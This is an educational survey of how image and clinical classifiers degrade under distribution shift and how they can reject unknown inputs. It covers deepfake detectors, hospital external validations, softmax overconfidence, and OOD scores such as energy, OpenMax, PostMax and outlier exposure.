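A detector may also lose accuracy because its original score was inflated. If a dataset's real pictures are compressed and its fakes are not, a detector can tell them apart by compression alone, which is shortcut learning. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) cites a later analysis of the GenImage dataset that found such shortcuts in compression and resolution. Ren and colleagues found GenImage the easiest dataset in their tests, with an average accuracy of 80%. They attribute this to overlap with the detectors' training data, but shortcuts may also have contributed.

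SAFE's collapse after sharing could mean that it relied on a shortcut or that compression destroyed a genuine cue. Removing the shortcut from the data and testing again can distinguish the two. With this in mind, Gushchin and colleagues generated each fake in their dataset from a description of a real picture, so that the real and fake images showed similar subjects, and matched the two groups in resolution, shape and compression quality.

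### Better tuning and newer training data

Weak training partly explains some of the worst results. Chandra and colleagues retrained their open-source image detectors on 60% of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images and tested them on the rest. The best reached 69% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best commercial product. One of the weaker detectors, at 63%, simply added a single trainable layer on top of a general-purpose vision model.

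Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, used that simple design and the same split of the images. They tried several vision models and learning rates and retrained the whole network, whereas the earlier version had adjusted only the top layer. Accuracy rose to 81%. With 789 test images, the one-point difference from the commercial product could easily be due to chance.

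This is evidence against the idea that open-source designs are inherently far behind, but it does not show that the detector can handle unfamiliar fakes. It had trained on 1,161 images from the same collection, so the test images were much closer to its training data than future fakes will be. Fakes also make up 61% of the test images, so a program that always answered "fake" would score 61%, compared with the detector's 81%.

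Another response is to keep retraining. Miyachi and Uys describe a detector that their own company, BitMind, builds from the winning entries in a continuous competition. The competition rewards some participants for fakes that fool the current detectors and others for better detectors. In results from July 2026, a version frozen that April had an AUROC of 0.915 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images and 0.822 on the videos. The best commercial detectors in the original study had scored 0.90 and 0.79.

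The comparison favours the newer system, since the commercial products dated from December 2024 and the fakes from that year were no longer new by 2026. A better test of the method is whether updates help with later generators. On a fixed set of images from recent generators, BitMind's November 2025 version scored 0.842, its January 2026 version 0.891 and its April version 0.902. The video scores rose from 0.864 to 0.936 over a similar period. The later versions had been trained on other output from those generators, but the November version had not. The November scores therefore show the size of the loss before retraining, and the gains show how well retraining repairs it once new fakes are available.

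Miyachi and Uys also tested the April version on fakes that participants made more than two months after it was frozen. It flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. This is encouraging for a detector that old, but the test included no real media, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

False alarms matter a great deal where fakes are rare, and an AUROC of 0.822 gives little indication of how many flags will be wrong. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real items, the detector caught 58% of the fake images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 24% of the fake videos. On a platform where 1% of the videos are fake, about four out of five flags would then be wrong because real videos far outnumber fakes, as with the rare species on the reserve.

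### Clinical models at new hospitals

Hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and record-keeping. Researchers therefore run external validations, testing a finished model at an institution that supplied none of its training data. In three well-known cases, performance fell for quite different reasons.

The WILDS tumour classifier of Koh and colleagues decides whether small patches of lymph-node tissue, seen under a microscope, contain breast cancer. The data come from 50 slides, ten from each of five hospitals. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. Half of the patches showed tumours in both training and testing, so a change in class frequencies can't explain the fall. The main visible difference between the hospitals is the colour of the tissue stain.

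Class frequencies did play a part in a study of pneumonia detection. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from about 47,000 patients at three American institutions. They trained a model on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from the third, Indiana University.

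They also tested for a cause. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, and a network could identify the institution from the image almost every time. The model could therefore raise its score by recognising the hospital, but this would not help it with X-rays from Indiana. Much of the apparent loss arose because the original score was too high.

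The records company Epic makes a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the system raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

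When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose to 0.80, about what Epic had reported. A large part of the gap may therefore come from how a successful prediction was defined rather than from Michigan's patients. An alert is of little use to doctors who have already recognised the illness, so the lower figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

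### A new scanner or an unknown disease

None of these three cases involves an unknown class. The patients, stains and records changed, but the correct answer was always one of the model's possible outputs, partly because of how developers word the labels. "Pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" cover every possible chest X-ray, just as "real" and "fake" are meant to cover every picture. If an X-ray shows only a lung tumour, "no pneumonia" is the correct label, even though the patient is seriously ill.

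By contrast, a model that chooses among named diseases may have no correct label for the X-ray with the tumour. If its labels are pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy, the X-ray belongs to an unknown class, and every answer the model can give is wrong. As with the buffalo in the fog, whether the class is unknown depends on whether the correct answer is among the labels, however familiar the image looks.

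The remedies differ too. If a new scanner is the problem, the hospital can retrain the model on its own labelled X-rays or adjust the threshold. Neither will enable the model to identify a tumour if tumour isn't one of its three labels. The model has to reject that X-ray and pass it to a doctor, at least until the developers add the label. External validation won't show whether the model can reject such X-rays if the researchers include only patients whose conditions are among its labels.

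## Why classifiers are confident about unknown inputs, and the scores used to reject them

To reject unknown inputs, a model needs a rejection score, which tends to be lower for them than for known inputs, and a threshold below which it rejects an input. The most obvious score is the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, which Chow's rule uses. Confidence carries some information about whether an input is known, but a classifier can be as confident that a porcupine is a hyena as it is about a real hyena.

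### From a photo to a probability

A neural network passes a photo through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer produces the features, a list of numbers that can be written as a vector φ. The final layer holds a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and uses them to compute a score for the class, called a logit:

z_k = w_k · φ + b_k

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

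p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the wildlife classifier had only three species, hyena, lion and elephant, and a photo of a hyena got logits of 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of hyena is 403.4 / 407.1, or 0.991. A photo of a porcupine then gets logits of 3, −2 and −3. The exponentials are much smaller, at 20.09, 0.14 and 0.05, but the probability of hyena is 20.09 / 20.27, which is also 0.991.

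The two probabilities are equal because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In both photos, the hyena logit is 5 higher than the lion logit and 6 higher than the elephant logit. Each logit is 3 lower for the porcupine photo, but lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

### Where the confidence comes from

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so 0.991 is only the probability of hyena given that the animal is one of the three species. Confidence is low only when at least two classes are nearly tied, and there is no reason a porcupine should look equally like a hyena and a lion.

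The exponential function makes near-ties rarer still. A logit lead of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 5 gives 148 to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many confident errors to this rapid growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

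The final layer is also a linear classifier, so it labels the unlimited space beyond the training data, which Scheirer and colleagues call open space. If the constants b_k are zero, scaling the feature vector scales every logit by the same factor. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67%. Doubling the feature vector raises it to 87%, and multiplying it by five raises it to 99.3%. Confidence therefore rises as the feature vector keeps its direction but moves farther from the training examples.

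Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for the input itself. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region l, the logits are a linear function of the input x, plus a constant:

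f(x) = V_l x + a_l

Each row of the matrix V_l belongs to one class. The theorem requires that no V_l has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues expect of almost any normally trained network. Then for almost every input x there is a class k whose probability approaches 1 as x is multiplied by an ever larger number α:

exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof follows the point αx as it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate eventually has the largest logit, by a margin that keeps growing.

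Photos have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. To test the effect on images, Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They then multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was about 8. After they brought the values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

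Real photos of unknown classes have a milder effect. The same network's average confidence was 95% on test pictures of its own ten classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 76% on pictures from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. The theorem rules out a guarantee of low confidence far from the data, but it doesn't show that a porcupine photo is far enough away for this to matter. For ordinary photos, the way softmax divides the probability is probably a more important cause of high confidence.

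Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the training data because the logits still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues also show that a classifier can avoid this problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. When an input is far from all the examples, the logits are nearly equal, and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

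### Softmax confidence as a baseline

High confidence on unknown inputs would do no harm if confidence on known inputs were always higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed the maximum softmax probability as a simple baseline score. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photos of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, yet the score separated these photos from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95. For the digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise, the AUROC was still 0.90.

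The score did worse when the unknown inputs resembled the known ones. When a program that sorted messages from 15 internet newsgroups was given messages from five others, the AUROC was 0.75. Another program, which labelled words in newspaper articles as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, had an average confidence of 93% on blog posts, and the AUROC was only 0.61. The blog posts used the same parts of speech in a different style, so this was a covariate shift, and rejecting them would not necessarily have been right.

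### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest way to use the information that softmax cancels out is to take the largest logit itself as the score. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed this for classifiers with many classes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) uses all the logits to compute a quantity called energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

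Energy is usually lower for known inputs, so the rejection score is the negative energy, −E(x).

| Score | Formula | Hyena (6, 1, 0) | Porcupine (3, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_k p_k | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Maximum logit | max_k z_k | 6 | 3 |
| Negative energy | log Σ_k exp(z_k) | 6.009 | 3.009 |

A threshold of 4.5 on either the maximum logit or the negative energy accepts the hyena and rejects the porcupine. No threshold on the softmax probability can do so. The three scores are related by a simple identity:

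log(max_k p_k) = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The log of the softmax confidence is the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Raising every logit by 3 raises both terms by 3, so the confidence does not change. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* reports softmax confidences of 1.0 for a picture from a known class and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

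Maximum logit and negative energy are almost the same when one class dominates, but both can differ greatly from softmax confidence when classes overlap. If a classifier listed spotted and brown hyenas separately, a poor photo of a hyena might get a logit of 6 for each hyena class and 0 for a third class. Its softmax confidence would be 0.50, even though the animal clearly belongs to a known class. The maximum logit would still be 6, and the negative energy would be 6.69. This will happen more often when a classifier lists more species that look alike.

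Logits below the maximum can also help detect unknown inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combined the maximum logit with several of the next largest, choosing how many for each model. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. On ImageNet, a standard photo dataset with 1,000 classes, their score reduced FPR95 by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

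However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that Maximum Concept Matching, a softmax score with an adjustable scaling constant, generally separates known from unknown inputs better than the maximum logit. The better choice depends partly on how large the logits of unknown inputs are, which varies between models.

### Distance from the training examples

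Logits show how far an input lies on one side of a boundary. A developer can instead measure how close its features are to those of the training examples, so that a porcupine far out on the hyena side gets a low score. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the features vary:

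score = max_k −(φ − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ − μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average feature vector of class k in the training set, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class.

Suppose there are only two features, and in hyena photos they vary independently around their averages with standard deviations of 2 and 1. A photo that differs from the average by 4 in the first feature has a squared distance of 4² / 2², or 4. One that differs by 4 in the second has a squared distance of 4² / 1², or 16. The second photo is more suspicious because hyena photos rarely differ that much from the average in the second feature. The full method also changes the input slightly to move it towards the nearest class before measuring, and combines distances from several layers of the network.

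A single average can be a poor summary of a class. If lions with and without manes form two separate clusters, their average may fall in the empty space between them, where an unknown animal would get a high score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this by comparing the input with individual training examples:

score = −‖u − u_(n)‖, where u = φ / ‖φ‖

Dividing φ by its length ‖φ‖ leaves only its direction. The method scales the training vectors in the same way, and u_(n) is the nth closest of them, where the developer chooses n. This score requires no assumptions about the shape of each class, but the system has to store feature vectors from the training set and search them for every new photo.

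In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) compared four of these scores on three pretrained networks. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a final layer on six CIFAR-10 classes, treating the other four as unknowns. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of score and network.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
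| Negative energy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are image classifiers, and CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions. The choice of network mattered much more than the choice of score. Distance scores did slightly better than the other scores with CLIP. They were close to guessing with the other two networks, possibly because distances count every feature, including those irrelevant to the six classes, whereas the final layer can learn to ignore those features.

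This test is small, and the unknown classes were new only to the final layer. They included frogs and trucks, which also appear in ImageNet, the dataset used to train ResNet-50's features. Still, it shows that a developer can't safely choose a score based on results from another network.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2016) introduced OpenMax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. The method combines distances with softmax to give the classifier an extra output for "unknown", and it needs no retraining.

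1. For each class, take the training photos that the classifier labelled correctly, and average their lists of logits.
2. Measure the distance from each of those photos to the class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the top 20 in the main experiment). This distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values.
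3. For a new photo, measure the distance to the average of each of its top-scoring classes. The Weibull distribution converts each distance into an estimated probability that the photo is too far away to belong to that class.
4. Reduce each of these logits in proportion to that probability, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes. Add up the amounts removed to make a logit for "unknown".
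5. Apply softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together. Reject the photo if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the porcupine is so far from the hyena average that OpenMax removes 80% of its hyena logit and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The hyena logit falls from 3 to 0.6, and the 2.4 removed becomes the logit for "unknown". After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.85 and hyena only 0.14. If OpenMax removes only 5% of the top logit for the photo of the real hyena, hyena still has a probability of 0.98.

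Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, because the estimated probability of "unknown" rises with distance from the class averages. The guarantee applies to distances between lists of logits, so OpenMax can still accept an unfamiliar shark whose logits are close to those of a known shark. For this reason, the final step also rejects inputs whose highest probability is below a threshold.

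Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 50,000 photos of known classes, 15,000 photos of unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images. These are artificial patterns that look meaningless to people but the network classifies with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Half of the inputs to be rejected were fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting, so its advantage on photos of unknown classes could well be smaller. A developer must also choose several settings, and Bendale and Boult used a sample of unknown images to choose theirs.

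### Accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones

OpenMax started a long line of more elaborate methods. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how much of the progress came from these methods rather than from better classifiers. They trained three methods on standard small datasets, holding back some classes as unknown. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95.

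They then tested a wide range of ImageNet classifiers on classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among classifiers of a single design, ResNet, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. The correlation was weaker across designs partly because a vision transformer, a newer type of network, did better than its accuracy predicted. Its earlier training had included classes that were supposed to be unknown.

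Vaze and colleagues also tested whether improving a classifier helps with unknowns, which a correlation alone would not show. They used TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training pictures and other standard techniques raised accuracy from 64% to 84%. With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.83.

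Earlier papers reported an AUROC of only 0.58 for the softmax baseline on the same task, largely because they trained the classifier too briefly. This made new methods look better than they were. When Vaze and colleagues trained ARPL + CS, the best competing method, with the same improvements, its average AUROC across six benchmarks differed from the maximum logit's by 0.03 points on a 100-point scale.

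Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation partly by calibration. A calibrated classifier is right, for example, 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual training loss rewards calibration, so a better classifier may also be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. But this argument applies to known classes, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on a porcupine, particularly if the network didn't need to detect quills to tell the known species apart.

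High accuracy also doesn't mean that most unknowns are easy to reject. In the ImageNet part of Vaze and colleagues' Semantic Shift Benchmark, a classifier with 79% accuracy had an AUROC of 0.79 on dissimilar unknown classes and 0.73 on similar ones.

### The length of the feature vector

Vaze and colleagues' other explanation involves the length of the feature vector, ‖φ‖. They trained a small network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length for known and unknown test pictures. The two averages started out similar, but the average for known pictures grew much more during training.

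The training loss for a picture is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. A longer feature vector lowers this loss if the classifier already gets the picture right, because it increases the correct logit's lead over the others, but raises it if the classifier tends to get the picture wrong. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of easy pictures and keeps those of difficult ones short. Unknown pictures tend to resemble the difficult ones, so their logits are smaller. Softmax removes much of this information, so Vaze and colleagues recommended using the maximum logit as the score.

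Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, found the reverse in large networks trained on ImageNet. In one example, they compared 20 photos of a known class with 100 photos that a vision transformer had mistaken for that class, 20 from each of five unknown collections. The average length was 3.48 for the known photos and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the unknown collections. These samples are small, but the researchers report the same pattern across several networks and kinds of unknown input.

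One explanation for classifiers' confidence about unknown photos is that these photos strongly activate features that are normally only weakly active for the predicted class. Many of these activations have little to do with the class, but they can add up to a large logit.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar reversal in other networks. They sorted each picture's features by size and compared the averages for known and unknown pictures. The largest features were weaker for unknown pictures in a CIFAR-10 network but stronger in an ImageNet network. Even so, the ImageNet network's average negative energy was lower for unknown pictures (12.3) than for known ones (17.2), so longer feature vectors don't always produce larger logits.

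The reversal weakens the case for the maximum logit in large models. Cruz and colleagues tested Hiera, a vision transformer from Meta, on seven collections of unknown photos, and softmax had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit on all of them. On photos of places, for example, softmax reached 0.83 and the maximum logit 0.75. But the two scores had almost the same FPR95, so the advantage of softmax appears mainly at stricter thresholds, which reject more than 5% of known inputs.

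### PostMax

Cruz and colleagues' method, PostMax, corrects for length directly. It also starts with a trained classifier and computes its score without unknown inputs.

1. Run the training photos through the classifier and keep those it labels correctly.
2. For each one, divide the top logit by the length of the feature vector: ℓ = max_k z_k / ‖φ‖.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to all these values. Like the Weibull distribution, it comes from extreme value theory. It has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ.
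4. For a new photo, calculate ℓ in the same way and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the fitted distribution that lies below ℓ:

Ψ(ℓ) = 1 − (1 + ξ(ℓ − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

5. Reject the photo if Ψ(ℓ) is below the threshold. Otherwise, give it the label with the top logit.

Suppose that, in a large network, a hyena image has a top logit of 6 and a feature vector of length 3, while a porcupine image has a top logit of 7 and a feature vector of length 5. By maximum logit, the porcupine would rank as more likely to be known. Dividing each logit by the vector's length gives 2.0 for the hyena and 1.4 for the porcupine, which reverses the order. If the fitted values are μ = 1, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.5, the final scores are 0.75 and 0.36, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject only the porcupine.

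In a small network, the same division could do harm. If the porcupine's feature vector is half as long as the other animal's (1.5 instead of 3), and its top logit is therefore 3 instead of 6, dividing gives 2.0 for both animals and removes the only evidence that separates them. A developer should therefore check how feature length behaves in their network before using PostMax.

The division also accounts for almost all of PostMax's ability to separate known from unknown inputs. Ψ always rises with ℓ, and PostMax fits one distribution for all classes, so converting ℓ to Ψ doesn't change how it ranks photos. Its AUROC would be essentially the same without the Pareto distribution.

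The distribution adds a scale that is easier to interpret. A score of 0.36 means that about 36% of correctly labelled training photos had a lower ℓ. It doesn't mean that there is a 36% chance that the porcupine is a hyena, although Cruz and colleagues describe the score as a proper probability that the input belongs to the class. The chance that an animal is known also depends on how often unknown animals pass the camera. Extreme value theory justifies the Pareto distribution for values above a high cut-off, but PostMax applies it to all the correctly labelled photos, so the theory doesn't guarantee a good fit.

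Cruz and colleagues present PostMax as a reply to Vaze and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" With two strong ImageNet classifiers, PostMax had a higher AUROC than softmax and the maximum logit on every unknown collection in the main test. This shows that a better score can improve the results of an already good classifier. It doesn't contradict the correlation, which is across different classifiers, and Cruz and colleagues agree that a good classifier is an important starting point.

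### Scoring methods in 2026

Several recent methods adjust the features before calculating a standard score such as energy. ReAct caps unusually large features, ASH sets most of the small ones to zero, and SCALE multiplies all of them by a factor that depends on how the total is spread among them. Guglielmo and Masana show that ASH and SCALE can fail on newer networks. Both methods use a scaling factor based on a ratio of sums, which is reliable only if no feature is negative, and many newer networks have negative features.

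Their alternative, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), sorts the features of each training photo from smallest to largest and averages the values at each rank across photos. It then replaces each feature of a new photo with the average for its rank. If the averages are 0.1, 0.9 and 3, a photo with features (0.2, 5, 1) becomes (0.1, 3, 0.9). Photos then differ only in the order of their features, so their feature vectors all have the same length. RAS therefore removes length from the score, as PostMax does.

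Guglielmo and Masana tested RAS with energy on eight combinations of dataset and network, and it had the lowest FPR95 in seven. The improvement was largest on newer designs. For an ImageNet vision transformer, FPR95 fell from 88% with energy alone to 55%, and for a large ConvNeXt network it fell from 93% to 45%. SCALE did better on the older ResNet-50, at 34% compared with 41% for RAS. Guglielmo and Masana gave the rival methods an advantage by using the best settings for each, whereas RAS has no settings to tune. RAS also left accuracy on known classes almost unchanged.

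Another approach tracks the path a photo's features take through the network's layers. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that two photos can have similar final features even if their paths differ. The method calculates the average path for each known class and trains a small network to predict how a photo's deviation from that path will change from one layer to the next. Large prediction errors suggest that the photo is unknown. The method adds this evidence to an existing score with a small fixed weight, and needs no unknown photos.

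De la Jara and colleagues compared results with and without the path on 38 networks and four benchmarks. They added it to Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales all feature vectors to the same length. This lowered FPR95 in 131 of the 152 cases, by an average of 4.33 points. It helped in all 76 CIFAR cases but in only 55 of the 76 ImageNet cases. With the nearest-neighbour score, the average reduction was 8.75 points.

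Both new methods help least with near unknowns. De la Jara and colleagues found that the remaining weakness was in the ImageNet tests whose unknown classes were most similar to the known ones. On one such test with ResNet-50, RAS lowered AUROC by 0.8 points, although it raised the average across all five unknown collections by 2.9 points. A photo of an unfamiliar antelope may have features that are normal in size, order and the path along which they developed, leaving these scores little to distinguish it from a photo of a wildebeest.

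## Training with stand-in unknowns, and what cannot be learned from known data

Scores such as energy rely on a network that learned only to tell the known classes apart. A developer can also train the network to reject unknown inputs. Nobody can collect these in advance, so the developer uses stand-in unknowns, which are examples chosen to represent them. At the reserve, these might be the old photos of cattle and trucks, a large set of web pictures, or artificial images. The choice is partly a guess about what the camera will photograph.

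### Three ways to train for unknowns

The most direct method is to add an eleventh class, "unknown", and train the network to give the stand-ins that label. The network will then reject a new animal only if the animal has features found in the stand-ins but not in the ten species.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this method. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did badly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It would probably have done better with more varied stand-ins.

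Outlier exposure keeps the original list of classes and trains the network to be unsure about outside pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual training loss:

L = E_known[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_outside[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

E stands for an average over pictures, y is the correct class of a known picture x, and x′ is an outside picture. The second term is smallest when the model assigns each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K. λ is that term's weight, which was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

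Suppose the three-species classifier gives a picture of a truck the same probabilities it gave the porcupine, including 0.991 for hyena. The second term is then 3.68, compared with a minimum of 1.10 when each species gets one third. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities for trucks. The developer hopes the network will also become less confident about porcupines, so that a threshold on softmax confidence can reject them.

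The first experiments justified this hope. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to varied web pictures, excluding any that were also in CIFAR. Its average AUROC on several collections of unknown images rose from 0.89 to 0.98. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it rose from 0.73 to 0.88. A house-number classifier even got better at rejecting emojis, although its stand-ins were ordinary photos.

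Variety mattered more than quantity. Using only 50,000 of the web pictures made almost no difference. In another test, which took the stand-ins for the CIFAR-10 classifier from CIFAR-100, detection improved as the number of stand-in classes rose from 10 to 30 but hardly at all beyond that.

The third method is to generate the unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues first tried adding noise to pictures, but the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unknowns. An earlier method trains an image generator alongside the classifier to produce pictures near the boundaries between known classes. This relies on unknown inputs resembling those pictures, but a porcupine may fall well inside the region the classifier assigns to hyenas.

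On CIFAR-10, this generator raised AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.90, and further training on real web pictures raised it to 0.97. The generator's inventors had tuned their method with samples of each kind of unknown input, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately did not do. Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more recent method, EOE, that uses a language model's knowledge in place of real outside data, so it depends on the model's ability to anticipate unknown inputs.

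### Outlier exposure on harder benchmarks

In a 2024 comparison, Wang and colleagues tested methods from open-set recognition and OOD detection on both fields' benchmarks. Outlier exposure did best on most of the standard small benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and the maximum logit as the score, it averaged an AUROC of 0.99 across six outside datasets, versus 0.94 for ordinary training. But on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the small benchmarks, it scored 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 for ordinary training.

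They then used a larger network and harder benchmarks. In three of these benchmarks, the known and unknown classes are of the same general kind, such as birds. They tried two sets of stand-ins, one of scenes (Places) and one of general web photos (YFCC15M). The table gives AUROC with the maximum logit, averaged over easy and hard unknown classes.

| Known and unknown classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, scenes | Outlier exposure, web photos |
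|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Birds | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Cars | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Aircraft | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely the stand-ins resemble the unknown test inputs. For each unknown picture, they measured the average distance between its features and those of the most similar stand-ins. Detection got worse as this distance grew. On the small benchmarks, the 300,000 random images used as stand-ins included close matches for many of the unknown test pictures. Replacing them with the much larger YFCC15M collection did not improve the results.

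Benchmark size is probably not the main problem, since outlier exposure with scenes slightly improved the ImageNet result. The losses were largest where the unknown class was another bird, car or aircraft. A network learns little from landscapes about how one bird differs from another, and the same difficulty would arise at a reserve with several similar antelopes. Developers there can't check the distance in advance, because calculating it requires pictures of the unknown animals.

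Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at recognising known classes in unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it. The exposed networks detected most kinds of unknown class better, but their accuracy on known classes under covariate shift, including blur, snow and fog, was more than 10% lower. A network that learns to be unsure about many kinds of unfamiliar picture may well become unsure about a buffalo in fog. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep accuracy on known classes almost unchanged, but a test on ordinary pictures would not reveal this loss.

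### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of stand-ins. Softmax confidence measures how sure the network is about which known label fits best, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. A detector needs to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. Both measures often agree with the correct answer, which is why they can do well on benchmarks, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they will.

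Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it was 95% accurate on those three classes. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to try to detect pictures of dogs, which were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. To recognise cats, the network had only needed to tell them from vehicles, and fur or four legs would have been enough.

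A model can also have low confidence on classes it knows. Many ImageNet photos contain objects from several known classes, and networks are often unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to tell these photos from pictures of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. At the reserve, a photo of a lion beside a hyena could get lower confidence than a photo of a porcupine.

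Some methods instead measure how much the network's answer varies among the settings that fit the training data. Li and colleagues point out that this variation shrinks as the developer adds more examples of known classes, even though the unknown classes remain just as unfamiliar. In their test with three known classes, more training data made detection worse.

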